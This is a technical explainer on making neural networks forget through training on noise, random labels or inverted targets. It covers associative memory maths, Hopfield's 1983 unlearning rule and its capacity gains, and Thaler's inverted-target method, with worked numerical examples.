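# Making neural networks forget by training on noise and corrupted targets

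## Stored associations and three ways noise can disturb them

One family of methods makes an artificial neural network lose something it has learned by training it on noise or on deliberately wrong answers. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network gives the wanted output for each example. No single weight holds a face or a fact, so nobody can delete one like a row in a database. Training a new network without the unwanted examples can take as much computation as training the old one did. Methods based on noise aim for a similar result with a short period of further training.

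The idea predates the current demand for it. The physicist John Hopfield used a version in 1983 to weaken false memories in a small model of associative memory, and the inventor Stephen Thaler later built another version into his patented neural modules. Privacy law then gave researchers a practical reason to work on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to the European "right to be forgotten". Researchers have since tried to remove artistic styles from image generators and dangerous knowledge from language models.

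### How weights hold an association

An association is a learned link from an input, or part of one, to an output, carried by the network's weights. The simplest network that can hold one is a single table of weights, a matrix W, which turns a list of numbers e into another list, We. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, illustrate it with cities and their countries. Each city has an input vector e, each country has an output vector u, and the network's answer is the country whose vector best matches We. An old recipe for storing the pairs, the Hebbian rule, multiplies every entry of u by every entry of e, which gives a table called the outer product ueᵀ, and adds the tables together:

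W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + …

When the input is e₁, the output is u₁ times (e₁·e₁) plus u₂ times (e₂·e₁) and so on. The dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, measures how much two inputs overlap. If the inputs have length 1 and do not overlap, the output is exactly u₁, but if e₁ and e₂ overlap, some of u₂ leaks in. *Spiking representation learning for associative memories*, a 2024 paper on brain-like memory models, calls this leakage crosstalk and notes that it also creates spurious memories, which are stable patterns that nobody stored.

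Ordinary training builds weights of much the same form. Suppose the target for input e is t, and the error is half the squared distance between We and t. One step of gradient descent, the standard training rule, replaces W with

W − η(We − t)eᵀ,

where η is the step size. The change is again an outer product, this time of the error and the input, a reading of gradient descent that *VisionHOPE* (2026) also adopts. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) extends the picture to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models: if the vectors for different items barely overlap, its weight matrices behave like weighted sums of outer products.

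By the same formula, the step also changes the output for any other input e′ by −η(We − t)(e·e′), in proportion to the overlap between e′ and e. For example, suppose a network has two input entries and one output, a score for "France". If Paris is (1, 0), Lyon is (0.8, 0.6) and the weights are (1, 1/3), both cities score 1. A single step of size 1 that trains Paris toward 0 changes the weights to (0, 1/3). Paris then scores 0, as intended, but Lyon drops to 0.2 even though it wasn't in the training. An input at right angles to Paris would have kept its score.

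Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found this geometry in real forgetting methods. In linear regression, they analysed gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the error on the deleted example. The extra error on a retained example grew with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. They then made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9, using either gradient ascent or training on random labels. With both methods, the digits whose hidden activations (the values computed inside the network) were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy.

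A network could avoid the problem only by giving every input its own direction, which would limit a d × d matrix to d inputs. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the best possible weights can store about p associations, where p log p = d²/2 for large d. For d = 1,000, that is about 46,000 associations instead of 1,000. Near this limit, each correct answer scores only slightly higher than its strongest competitor, so a small disturbance could change the answer. Shared weights also cause catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of earlier learning through later training or through storing too much.

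### Networks that reproduce their own input

An autoassociative network learns to reproduce its own input, so that it can complete or recognise stored patterns. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes such a memory as one that retrieves content from partial or corrupted information and corrects errors as it does so. The standard example is Hopfield's 1982 network, which can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron.

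For example, a network can store the pattern p = (1, 1, −1, −1) in the matrix W = ppᵀ/4. Given p, it returns p, and given the incomplete pattern (1, 1, −1, 0), it returns (0.75, 0.75, −0.75, −0.75). The signs of these numbers match p, including the missing last entry. A Hopfield network repeats this kind of step until nothing changes.

If the input is a pattern the network has never stored, (1, −1, 1, −1), the output is (0, 0, 0, 0). The reconstruction error is the distance between an input and the network's reproduction of it. It is 0 for the stored pattern and 2 for the new one. A low error therefore indicates that a pattern is stored, and forgetting a pattern means that its error rises toward the level of patterns the network never stored.

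Larger networks behave similarly. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) reports that when networks with more weights than their data require are trained by standard methods to reproduce their input, they store the training examples as attractors. An attractor is a state that nearby inputs move toward when the network's output is repeatedly fed back in as its input.

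### Noise in the input, the target and the weights

A training example pairs an input with a target, and the network's weights connect the two. Noise can be added to any of the three, and small amounts usually do no harm. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) derives the objective that noisy training minimises. It shows that noise in the inputs or weights favours smoother functions, while weak noise in the outputs changes the objective only by a constant. In simulations, input noise improved performance on new data.

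Much of an association remains under heavy input noise if the target stays correct. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers after replacing each pixel, with a fixed probability, by a random value. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy on clean test images was around 70% or better on all three datasets, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell to chance only as the training images became pure noise. The random pixels cancel out over many examples, leaving the average image of each class, and the network learns to match new images to those averages.

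Noise in the target obeys a different rule, which Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018), in *Noise2Noise*, introduce with unreliable measurements of a room's temperature. Call the measurements y, their average m and the estimate z. Then

average of (z − y)² = (z − m)² + variance of y.

No choice of z affects the variance, so the best estimate is m. A network trained on squared error solves this problem for every input at once, so its output for each input moves toward the average of that input's targets. Noise scattered evenly around the right answer therefore doesn't erase what the network has learned. Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from photographs. It scored 31.63 decibels on a standard measure of image quality when trained on clean targets and 31.61 when trained on noisy ones.

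For the network to forget, the average target has to change. If the trainer draws targets without regard to the input, their average is the same for every input in the set, and the output drifts toward that value. Random images whose pixels range evenly from black to white pull the output toward flat mid-grey. In the Paris example, targets of 1 and −1 chosen by coin toss would pull the score toward 0. The result depends on the loss, since absolute error leads to the median instead of the mean. It also depends on drawing new targets throughout training. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) notes that ordinary training easily fits data that random noise has completely corrupted, so a network that repeatedly sees the same wrong target may memorise it.

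The same logic applies to classifiers, though the loss is different. A classifier gives each of C classes a probability, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. If each training step uses a fresh label drawn with equal chances, the average loss is lowest when every class has probability 1/C. On average, training lowers the score of class k in proportion to pₖ − 1/C, where pₖ is the class's current probability. With ten classes, the score of a class at 0.97 is pushed down strongly, while the score of a class at 0.1 stays the same on average. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) sets equal probabilities as an explicit target, which amounts to making the prediction as uncertain as possible.

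Many methods instead draw only from the wrong labels. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. With ten classes, the average target is 0 for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others. This trains the network to avoid the right answer, which goes further than making it uncertain.

Random labels in small doses can help a model learn. *DisturbLabel* (2016) improved image classifiers by falsifying a few labels, chosen anew at each training step. But training only on random labels for the examples to be forgotten eventually harms predictions on the retained examples too. Dolgova and Stich analysed this in a two-class model that also shrinks its weights slightly at each step. When training ran to the end, the model's average prediction moved toward even odds on retained examples as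 well as forgotten ones. Practitioners therefore stop early, or add a second term to the loss that keeps training the model on correct labels for everything else.

Noise in the weights affects wanted and unwanted associations alike. If a matrix N of random numbers is added to W, the output for an input e becomes We + Ne. The disturbance Ne has the same typical size for every input of the same length, and an association survives if its margin is large enough to withstand it. Any selectivity has to come from later training, which repairs some associations and leaves others broken.

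### What counts as having forgotten

Targeted forgetting removes chosen associations while protecting the others. It starts by dividing the data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the examples on which the model must maintain its performance. The usual standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Because training involves chance, careful studies train several reference models and judge results against the variation among them.

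A model can meet this standard and still classify examples in the forget set correctly. A classifier that was never trained on a particular photograph of a cat will probably still classify it as a cat, because it learned from photographs of other cats. A model that has correctly forgotten the photograph should do the same.

Matching the reference can also require learning something new. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, built a toy dataset with an easy shortcut and a harder clue. The harder clue pointed one way in most of the data and the opposite way in a small group, scaled so that the two cancelled out. A network trained on everything relied on the shortcut. Retraining without the small group made the network learn the harder clue and almost stop using the shortcut. Training on random labels did not produce this change, even with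 further training on the retain set. When the deleted group was 1% of the data, the shortcut stayed about fifty times as strong as the harder clue. The example is artificial, but it shows why a method that only weakens old associations can miss its target.

An association that is absent from a network's outputs is hidden if someone can still recover it from the network more easily than from a retrained reference. Otherwise it is removed. The crudest way to hide a class is to delete its output unit, which stops the classifier from ever naming the class but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no score computed from outputs alone can rule out such a case.

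Two tools can detect associations that a network's outputs don't reveal. A probe is a small, usually linear, model trained on hidden activations to find out what information they hold. A relearning test measures how fast a forgotten association returns under brief further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that neither result should be zero, because a probe can find traces of a class even in a network that never saw it, if the class resembles others. A result well above the range of retrained models indicates that the association was hidden rather than erased, while a result well below that range means that the method erased more than retraining would have.

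A network can produce the right outputs after forgetting while its hidden activations differ greatly from those of a retrained model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used a published method called Amnesiac to remove one class from an image classifier. Accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 97.87% on the rest. The classifier's hidden activations for the forgotten class scored 0.087 for similarity to retrained models, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. A separately retrained model scored 0.800, and the original classifier scored 0.580 before any forgetting, so Amnesiac had moved the network away from the retrained models. This score does not show whether the class can still be recovered, so probes and relearning tests are also needed.

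### Unlearning and untraining

Retraining a reference model requires choosing which examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has been used for two different choices. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set, so its reference is a model retrained without those examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so its reference is a model that never saw any instance of it.

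They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to recognise shapes, and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star because there were few others like it. After unlearning, it fails on both shapes. This distinction matters for corrupted data, because methods built for untraining fail badly when the forget set contains only some of the corrupted examples. The model still learns the same behaviour from the rest.

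Untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept, so removing a whole class from an image classifier, whether by wrong labels or by learned noise, does both. Training on wrong labels for selected individual images is an attempt at untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues also class the 2020 work of Golatkar, Achille and Soatto on classifiers as untraining, because its motive was deleting personal data. For them, unlearning includes removing concepts such as "not safe for work" from image generators, which is one use of a method called SalUn, and removing dangerous knowledge from language models, which is the purpose of RMU. RMU trains a model's hidden activations toward a random vector. Making an image generator forget a list of specific pictures, or a language model forget specific texts, is untraining.

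The older work fits the distinction between untraining and unlearning less neatly. Thaler's inverted targets are closer to untraining because they act on particular stored patterns. Hopfield's procedure weakens spurious memories that were never in the training data, so there is no forget set to leave out and neither definition applies. Adding noise to the weights is untraining if the training that follows leaves out a list of records, and unlearning if it leaves out everything that teaches a skill.

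## Unlearning from random starting states in Hopfield networks

The oldest method in this family weakens false memories without first identifying them. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer applied it in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983) to the autoassociative network that Hopfield had described a year earlier. The method uses noise only to set the network's starting state. They let the network settle from this random state, then changed the weights slightly to make it less likely to settle in the same place again.

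### States, weights and energy

A Hopfield network has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1. Every pair of neurons shares one weight, the same in both directions. To store P patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hebbian rule again adds up outer products, here of each pattern with itself, and leaves the diagonal at zero because no neuron connects to itself. The weight between two neurons therefore goes up by 1 for each pattern in which their states agree and down by 1 for each pattern in which they differ.

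To recall a pattern, the user puts the network in a starting state s, such as a damaged copy of the pattern. The neurons update one at a time, in random order. Neuron i adds up the states of the other neurons, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to neuron i. The neuron's state becomes +1 if this input, hᵢ, is positive and −1 if it is negative. The process ends when every neuron's state matches the sign of its input.

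It always does end, and the proof uses a quantity that physicists call the energy:

E(s) = −Σ Wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Whenever neuron i switches to match its input, the energy falls by 4|hᵢ|. The network has finitely many states, so the energy must eventually stop falling. The states where it stops are the attractors, which are local minima of the energy. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it.

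With Hebbian weights, the energy has a second form that shows where the valleys are:

E(s) = NP − (p₁·s)² − (p₂·s)² − …

A state identical to p₁ has the largest possible overlap with it, p₁·s = N, and therefore a very low energy. Reversing every sign in p₁ gives a state with the same energy, so each memory has a mirror image with equally low energy.

### A memory that nobody stored

A state can also have low energy because it overlaps moderately with several patterns at once, which is how spurious memories arise. Hopfield and his colleagues give an example with 16 neurons, in which the first eight can stand for a name and the last eight for a colour. The code for black is the exact opposite of the code for white, and the code for grey resembles both equally.

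| | Name | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, white | + + + + − − − − | + + − + − + − − |
| Walter, black | + + + + − − − − | − − + − + − + + |
| Harold, grey | + + − − + + − − | + − − + + − − + |
| Walter, grey (spurious) | + + + + − − − − | + − − + + − − + |

"Walter, grey" has an overlap of 8 with each of the three stored patterns, so all three push on the neurons with equal strength. On the name neurons, two patterns push toward Walter and one toward Harold. On the colour neurons, white and black cancel out, leaving only the push toward grey. Every neuron receives an input of at least 5 in the direction of its current state, so the network stays in that state. At each neuron, the spurious memory has the value shared by most of the three stored patterns.

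Its energy is −144, compared with −208 for each real memory, so its valley is shallower. Hopfield and colleagues found the same tendency when they analyzed such states mathematically. They add that such a false memory is more stable if the two names have similar codes, as Harold and Harry might.

### The unlearning rule

Each unlearning trial starts by setting every neuron to +1 or −1 at random. The network runs until it settles in some state s\*, and the weights then change, off the diagonal, by

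W ← W − ε s\*s\*ᵀ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is the Hebbian rule with its sign reversed and a much smaller step. It raises the energy of any state s by ε[(s\*·s)² − N], which is largest for s\* itself. In the 16-neuron example, unlearning "Walter, grey" once raises its energy by 240ε and that of each real memory by 48ε. If every trial ended in "Walter, grey" and ε were 0.01, the false memory would stop being stable after 34 trials. The three real ones would survive until the 186th.

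Some trials end in real memories and weaken those too. This was part of the original purpose, because random starts led to some stored memories much more often than to others. Hopfield and his colleagues nicknamed this the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. Memories that random starts reach more often weaken more, so the stored memories become more equally accessible.

Hopfield and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with 32 neurons, five memories and ε = 0.01. Before unlearning, the most accessible memory attracted about three times as many random starts as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and also reduced the share of starts that ended in spurious memories. Clipping the weights or adding a threshold did not produce an equivalent improvement. They presume the reason is a lack of feedback, since neither change depends on which states the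 network reaches. They also warn that too much unlearning destroys the stored memories.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that a similar process occurs in the brain. Their article, *The function of dream sleep* (1983), suggests that rapid-eye-movement sleep removes undesirable modes of interaction among cells in the cerebral cortex through "reverse learning", in which dreaming weakens the dream's trace in the brain.

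This is a hypothesis about the brain, and the simulation shows only that such a mechanism could work mathematically. Hopfield's group had developed its model independently. According to *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), Crick and Mitchison retreated in 1986 to the weaker claim that people dream "to reduce fantasy and obsession". Sleep may also reinforce memories through replay, in which the brain reactivates patterns from earlier experience, according to neuroscience research cited in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026).

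A user who knows exactly which memory to delete can remove it more directly. In a Hebbian network, subtracting p₂p₂ᵀ in full reverses the step that stored p₂ and leaves exactly the weights that the other patterns would have produced alone. This gives the retrained reference without any retraining. Subtracting "Walter, black" from the example also eliminates "Walter, grey", which is stable only when both Walters are stored. But this method requires a complete copy of the pattern, as does Thaler's later training on inverted patterns, and nobody has such a copy of a spurious memory. Unlearning from random starts needs no copy, but the user cannot choose what the network loses.

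### Why random starts find unwanted states

A random state resembles no particular memory. In a network of 1,000 neurons, it matches any given memory at about 500 neurons, give or take 16. Where the network settles from there depends on how many attractors there are and how wide their basins are. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, argue that unlearning works because spurious states are exponentially more abundant than stored patterns, so a network that starts from a random state is more likely to settle in a spurious one. Benedetti and Ventura (2023), in *Training neural networks with structured noise improves classification and generalization*, note that a network that starts with almost no overlap with a memory typically still has very little when it settles.

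*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes two kinds of unwanted state. Some are mixtures of stored patterns, like "Walter, grey". These combine an odd number of patterns, since the majority vote could end in a tie with an even number. Others, called glassy states, do not correspond to any combination of a few patterns. Both kinds multiply once the network holds too many patterns.

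The rule weakens any state the network reaches from a random start, whether it is a false memory or a real one. This works as long as most of those states are unwanted, which is a safe assumption for random patterns above a certain load but less safe for real data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) observes that an overloaded network can begin to generalise if its patterns are samples from a structured distribution, although researchers long treated spurious states as defects. For example, an attractor that blends many handwritten sevens might be more useful than a copy of any one of them.

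### How far unlearning raises the capacity

The load is the number of stored patterns per neuron, P/N. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes every neuron toward the correct state, while the other patterns add a random disturbance. If the push has size 1, the disturbance is typically about √(P/N). At a load of about 0.14, the resulting errors start to cause further errors, and the network loses all its memories at once.

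Unlearning helps because it reduces the disturbance more than the push. The effect is easiest to calculate for a variant that Nokura proposed in 1996. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) studied this variant with the methods of statistical physics in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*. The variant keeps the neurons so noisy that they barely influence one another, instead of letting the network settle. It then measures how strongly each pair still tends to agree and subtracts a multiple of these correlations from the weights.

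At a load of 0.2 and with one choice of settings, Nokura's formulas imply that the push falls from 1 to 0.67 and the disturbance from 0.45 to 0.21, so the ratio of push to disturbance improves from 2.2 to 3.1. For the same settings, Takeuchi and colleagues estimate a capacity of 0.272 patterns per neuron, about twice the Hebbian limit. Their estimate relies on an approximate formula for the correlations and does not apply directly to the 1983 rule.

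The 1983 rule can do considerably better if the user stops at the right time. Ventura (2024) tracked the stability of every neuron in every memory in *Demolition and Reinforcement of Memories in Spin-Glass-like Neural Networks*. Stability is the neuron's input relative to the typical size of its weights, counted as positive if the input favours the correct state. As unlearning proceeds, the lowest stability in the network rises above zero, peaks, and then falls below zero again. The network recalls all the memories perfectly only while the lowest stability is positive.

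This window narrows as the number of patterns per neuron rises, and it disappears at 0.589, more than four times the Hebbian limit. For a network with 800 neurons and 240 memories, in which each trial subtracts a hundredth of one pattern's outer product, the window runs from about 12,000 to 27,000 trials according to Ventura's fitted formulas. With fewer trials, interference still spoils some memories, and with more, unlearning has begun to damage them.

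*Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that adds one randomly chosen stored pattern each time it subtracts a settled state. Unlike ordinary unlearning, this procedure can run indefinitely without destroying the memories. It makes them retrievable from imperfect cues at any load below 1, the theoretical maximum for networks with symmetric weights.

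*Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns* (Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2026) extended the method to patterns in which one of the two states is more common. Ordinary Hebbian storage handles such patterns badly. In networks of 500 neurons at a load of 0.4, the extended version produced wider basins than the pseudo-inverse rule, a standard formula that calculates the weights from all the patterns at once. But daydreaming needs the original patterns at every step, while the 1983 rule needs only the weights.

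### Unlearning as training with noise

It is not obvious why weakening false memories should make the real ones more stable, and Ventura writes that the mechanism is not completely understood. Benedetti and Ventura offer a partial explanation, which starts from a training method that Elizabeth Gardner and two colleagues published in 1989. Their method takes a stored pattern p, flips some of its entries at random to make a noisy copy s, and corrects the weights of each neuron that would respond wrongly to s. If r is the network's response to s after one update, the symmetric version of the method changes the weights by

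(λ/2N) [(psᵀ + spᵀ) − (rsᵀ + srᵀ)],

where λ sets the step size. The first bracket strengthens the link from the noisy copy to the correct pattern, and the second weakens the link from the noisy copy to the network's own response. If the response is already correct, the two cancel.

When the noise is so heavy that s has almost no overlap with p, the first bracket's contributions point in unrelated directions and average to nearly zero over many trials, leaving only the second bracket. If s is also a state in which the network has settled, the response r equals s, and the change becomes −(λ/N)ssᵀ, which is the 1983 rule. Benedetti and Ventura prove that the two methods coincide in this case when the steps are small relative to the size of the network. They also trained a 500-neuron network with each method at a load of 0.5, and the two sets of weights were strongly correlated.

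The kind of noise makes a large difference. If s is completely random, Gardner's method leads back to ordinary Hebbian weights and gains nothing. Settled states work better because, as Benedetti and Ventura found, subtracting one tends to strengthen the neurons whose stability is close to zero, which are the most at risk of flipping to the wrong state. Settled states showed no such tendency in a network with random weights, which held no memories. Unlearning therefore depends on traces that the stored patterns have left in the weights.

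### Memories that return after an overload

The experiments of Marinari and colleagues show most clearly how much of these traces survives an overload. The researchers stored random patterns with the Hebbian rule, then ran unlearning trials that each subtracted a hundredth of one pattern's outer product. A memory counted as recovered if the network, when started from that memory, settled in a state that differed from it in at most 2% of the neurons. Most of the networks had 200 neurons, and the results are averages over 50 sets of random patterns.

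Below the Hebbian limit, the network could recall everything from the start. Unlearning made no difference at first but eventually destroyed all the memories. Above the limit, the network initially recalled nothing. As the trials went on, the number of retrievable memories rose to a peak and then fell back to zero. At the peak, the network could recall nearly all its patterns up to a load of about 0.8, and a rough extrapolation to very large networks gives a limit of 0.86. These figures are higher than Ventura's 0.589 because recall counted as successful even with a few wrong neurons. When Marinari and colleagues counted only perfect recall, the first failures appeared at a load of about 0.6, in agreement with the earlier result.

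The random starting states contained no information about the stored patterns, and the unlearning trials used only these states and the weights. The information needed to retrieve the memories must therefore have been in the overloaded weights already, which means overloading had blocked retrieval without erasing the memories.

The energy formula leads to the same conclusion, even for loads at which unlearning no longer helps. In a network with 200 neurons and 240 stored patterns, a load of 1.2, a stored pattern has an energy of about −39,800, while a random pattern that was never stored has an energy near 0, give or take 4,400. Anyone with a copy of a pattern can therefore check whether the network once stored it, even though the network can't recall it.

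The recovery test starts the network in the memory itself, so it shows that the memory is stable again but not that a damaged cue would lead to it. Benedetti and Ventura cite simulations in which unlearning also gave the memories wide basins of attraction at loads up to about 0.6.

Marinari and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with bounded weights, because the connections between real neurons can't grow without limit. After every change, they cut back any weight outside the range −0.4 to 0.4. In a network of 200 neurons, storing one pattern changed each weight by about 0.07, so six changes in the same direction were enough to reach the limit. With bounded weights, new patterns gradually displace old ones. The network retains only a few recent patterns, but its memory never collapses suddenly.

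Unlearning roughly tripled the number of retrievable memories. At a load of 0.4, extrapolation to very large networks gives 0.043 retrievable memories per neuron before unlearning and 0.139 after the best number of trials, or about 11% and 35% of the stored patterns. The best number of trials was lower than with unbounded weights, and the same number worked well over a wide range of loads. The network with unbounded weights could still hold far more memories at its peak.

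Marinari and colleagues also alternated phases of learning and unlearning over many cycles. With unbounded weights and a load of 0.8, this worked well only if the two phases almost exactly balanced. When unlearning outweighed learning, the network lost every memory. With bounded weights and a load of 1.2, a broad range of settings worked well, with 20 to 40 learning steps and 50 to 120 unlearning steps per cycle. Each unlearning step was a tenth the size of a learning step. The best of these settings was only slightly better than a single round of learning followed by unlearning. They argue that evolution could find such a broad optimum more easily than a narrow one, though they describe their model as highly stylised.

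Bounded weights also make it harder to tell whether a lost memory is still stored in the network. An unbounded Hebbian weight is a sum of contributions from each pattern, so any known pattern can be subtracted exactly. A bounded weight discards whatever would take it past the limit, so subtracting a pattern no longer restores the weights that the others would have produced. At a load of 0.4, unlearning brought back about a quarter of the stored patterns, so these must still have been present in the weights. Nearly two thirds stayed lost, and the experiment can't show whether the limit on the weights had erased them or a better method could have recovered them.

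## Thaler's neural modules and the inverted training target

In a Hebbian network, a user can delete a known pattern by subtracting its outer product from the weights. A network with hidden layers doesn't store patterns as separate terms in its weights, so deleting one requires training. Stephen Thaler proposed a way to do this for a system called DABUS ("device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience"). His patent application *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (2015) describes a large collection of small autoassociative networks that link up to form ideas and separate again when an idea proves worthless. The application led to his patent *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states* (2019).

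Thaler also hoped the system might produce artificial consciousness. The forgetting step doesn't depend on whether it does, and it is simple enough to check on paper.

### Modules that link into chains

DABUS starts as a swarm of disconnected networks, according to Imagination Engines, Thaler's company. Each network, or module, trains on a group of related patterns until it reproduces them with low error. Thaler says a module "resonates" with a pattern when this error is low.

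A chain begins when one module produces a pattern, either in response to an input or because random changes to its weights disturb it. The system broadcasts the pattern to other modules until one resonates. That module joins the chain, and the system broadcasts its output in turn. In Thaler's musical example, 10,000 modules store random four-note melodies. The module whose memory is closest to the opening theme outputs a variation, which becomes the next bar. Such chains often loop back to their opening theme.

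If the modules train while a pattern circulates, their memories move closer together and the chain becomes more likely to form again. A monitoring system called the thalamobot watches for new chains, for example through a camera pointed at a display of the modules' errors. It can raise the learning rate to strengthen a chain that connects to modules representing success, or add noise to break up a chain that connects to modules representing failure.

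### Two ways to break a chain

One of Thaler's methods replaces the training target with its complement, in which each activation a becomes 1 − a. A module that has stored the pattern 1100 would train with 1100 as its input and 0011 as its target, which raises its reconstruction error for 1100. When another module broadcasts that pattern, the retrained module no longer resonates, and the chain breaks at that point.

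Thaler calls a network of this kind "naughto-associative". It learns patterns of one type by training with targets identical to the inputs, and spoils memories of any other type by training with targets that are the complements of the inputs. He defines the term by how the network keeps unwanted memories from forming, but he also proposes using the method on chains that already exist.

The other method raises the noise level during training, so that the modules "learn the noise patterns and forget their stored memories". Thaler defines noise broadly, as variation in the weights, the biases or the neurons' internal workings. Elsewhere he describes erasure as networks training on random patterns. He doesn't specify the training targets in either passage, although the outcome depends on them.

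Attempts to break a link between modules can also fail. In one version of the design, the connection between two modules changes in proportion to (½ − δ₁)(½ − δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are their reconstruction errors. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.16 and the connection strengthens. Raising one error to 0.9 makes the product −0.16, which weakens the connection as intended. But if both errors rise to 0.9, the product is 0.16 again, so spoiling the memory in both modules would strengthen the connection.

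### An inverted target in a linear module

Thaler's modules have several layers, but a single weight matrix W is enough to show the main effects. Rescaling the activations from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] turns the complement of a pattern into its negative. Let x be a unit-length pattern that the module reproduces exactly, so Wx = x. The trainer presents x as the input and −x as the target.

Each step of gradient descent moves the output a fraction r of the way to the target, where r is the learning rate. The output therefore remains a multiple of x. If it is cx before a step, the new value of c is

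(1 − r)c − r.

The distance between c and −1 starts at 2 and shrinks by the factor 1 − r at each step. After k steps,

c = −1 + 2(1 − r)ᵏ.

If the targets are instead fresh random patterns that average to zero, the output fades, and on average c = (1 − r)ᵏ. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two procedures give these values:

| Steps | c with inverted target | Average c with random targets |
|---|---|---|
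| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 20 | −0.76 | 0.12 |
| 50 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The inverted target works faster than random targets. It produces a reconstruction error of 1 − c for x, so if modules link whenever the error is below 0.5, the link breaks after three steps. Random targets of length 1 typically take six or seven steps.

During training on the inverted target, c crosses zero between the sixth and seventh steps, and stopping there would leave almost nothing of x. A single step with r = ½ would subtract exactly xxᵀ and bring c to zero. If training continues until the module has learned its new target, c ends near −1. The module then fails to recognise x but returns the whole pattern with its signs reversed.

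Anyone can recover the pattern from such a module, even without already having a copy of the pattern. If x was the only stored pattern, W began as xxᵀ and ended as −xxᵀ, so the output for any input z is −(x·z)x. One random input is therefore almost certain to reveal x, up to its sign and size, while a module that had never stored anything would return zero. The reconstruction error also shows that x was stored, because it is now 2 for x, compared with 1 for an unrelated pattern of the same length that the module has never seen.

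A relearning test, by contrast, would suggest that the inverted module had forgotten x more thoroughly than a blank one, even though its weights still contain the whole pattern. If the trainer restores the correct target and keeps r at 0.1, the output needs 29 steps to climb from −x to 0.9x, but only 22 from zero.

### Damage to related memories

As with Paris and Lyon, training on one input also changes the output for others that overlap with it. Suppose that the module reproduces a second pattern y, also of length 1, whose overlap with x is s = x·y. With the inverted target, every step changes W by a multiple of xxᵀ, so the total change in the output for y is

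(c − 1)s times x.

This is the average change with random targets, so for a given c, random and inverted targets do the same damage on average. However, the inverted target lowers c further if training continues.

For example, let x = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and y = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). They differ only in the third entry, and their overlap is 0.5. When random targets have brought the average c to 0, the average output for y is (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25). All the signs are correct, so a unit that rounds each entry to plus or minus 0.5 would restore y. When the inverted target has brought c to −1, the output for y is (0, 0, 1, 0). Three of the four entries are now 0, and the reconstruction error is 1, as high as for a pattern that was never stored.

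The retrained reference is a new module that learns only y, so its weights are yyᵀ. For the input x it returns half of y, because the two patterns are similar. Random targets instead bring the average output for x to zero, and the inverted target brings it to −x, so neither method matches the reference.

The trainer can protect y by continuing to train on it with the correct target, as Thaler's definition of a naughto-associative network implies. In a linear module this can work unless x is a weighted sum of the patterns to be kept, because a linear module that reproduces those patterns must also reproduce x. A multilayer module can avoid this limit, because its output for a weighted sum of inputs need not be the same weighted sum of its outputs.

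### Learning noise without forgetting

Training on random targets replaces x with traces of noise. In the example with r = 0.1 and random targets of length 1, the output for x eventually consists mostly of the latest targets and has a typical length of 0.23. With r = 1, the module would return the last noise pattern. A lower learning rate leaves less noise in the output but takes longer to remove x.

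This works only if x is the input. Thaler's phrase about training on random patterns could also mean that a module receives a random pattern z and learns to reproduce it, which is ordinary autoassociative training on noise. Each step then changes W by

r(z − Wz)zᵀ.

If the random inputs have length 1 and point equally often in all directions, the average of W moves toward the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − r/n, where n is the number of entries in a pattern. Individual steps disturb the output for x slightly, but its average stays at x.

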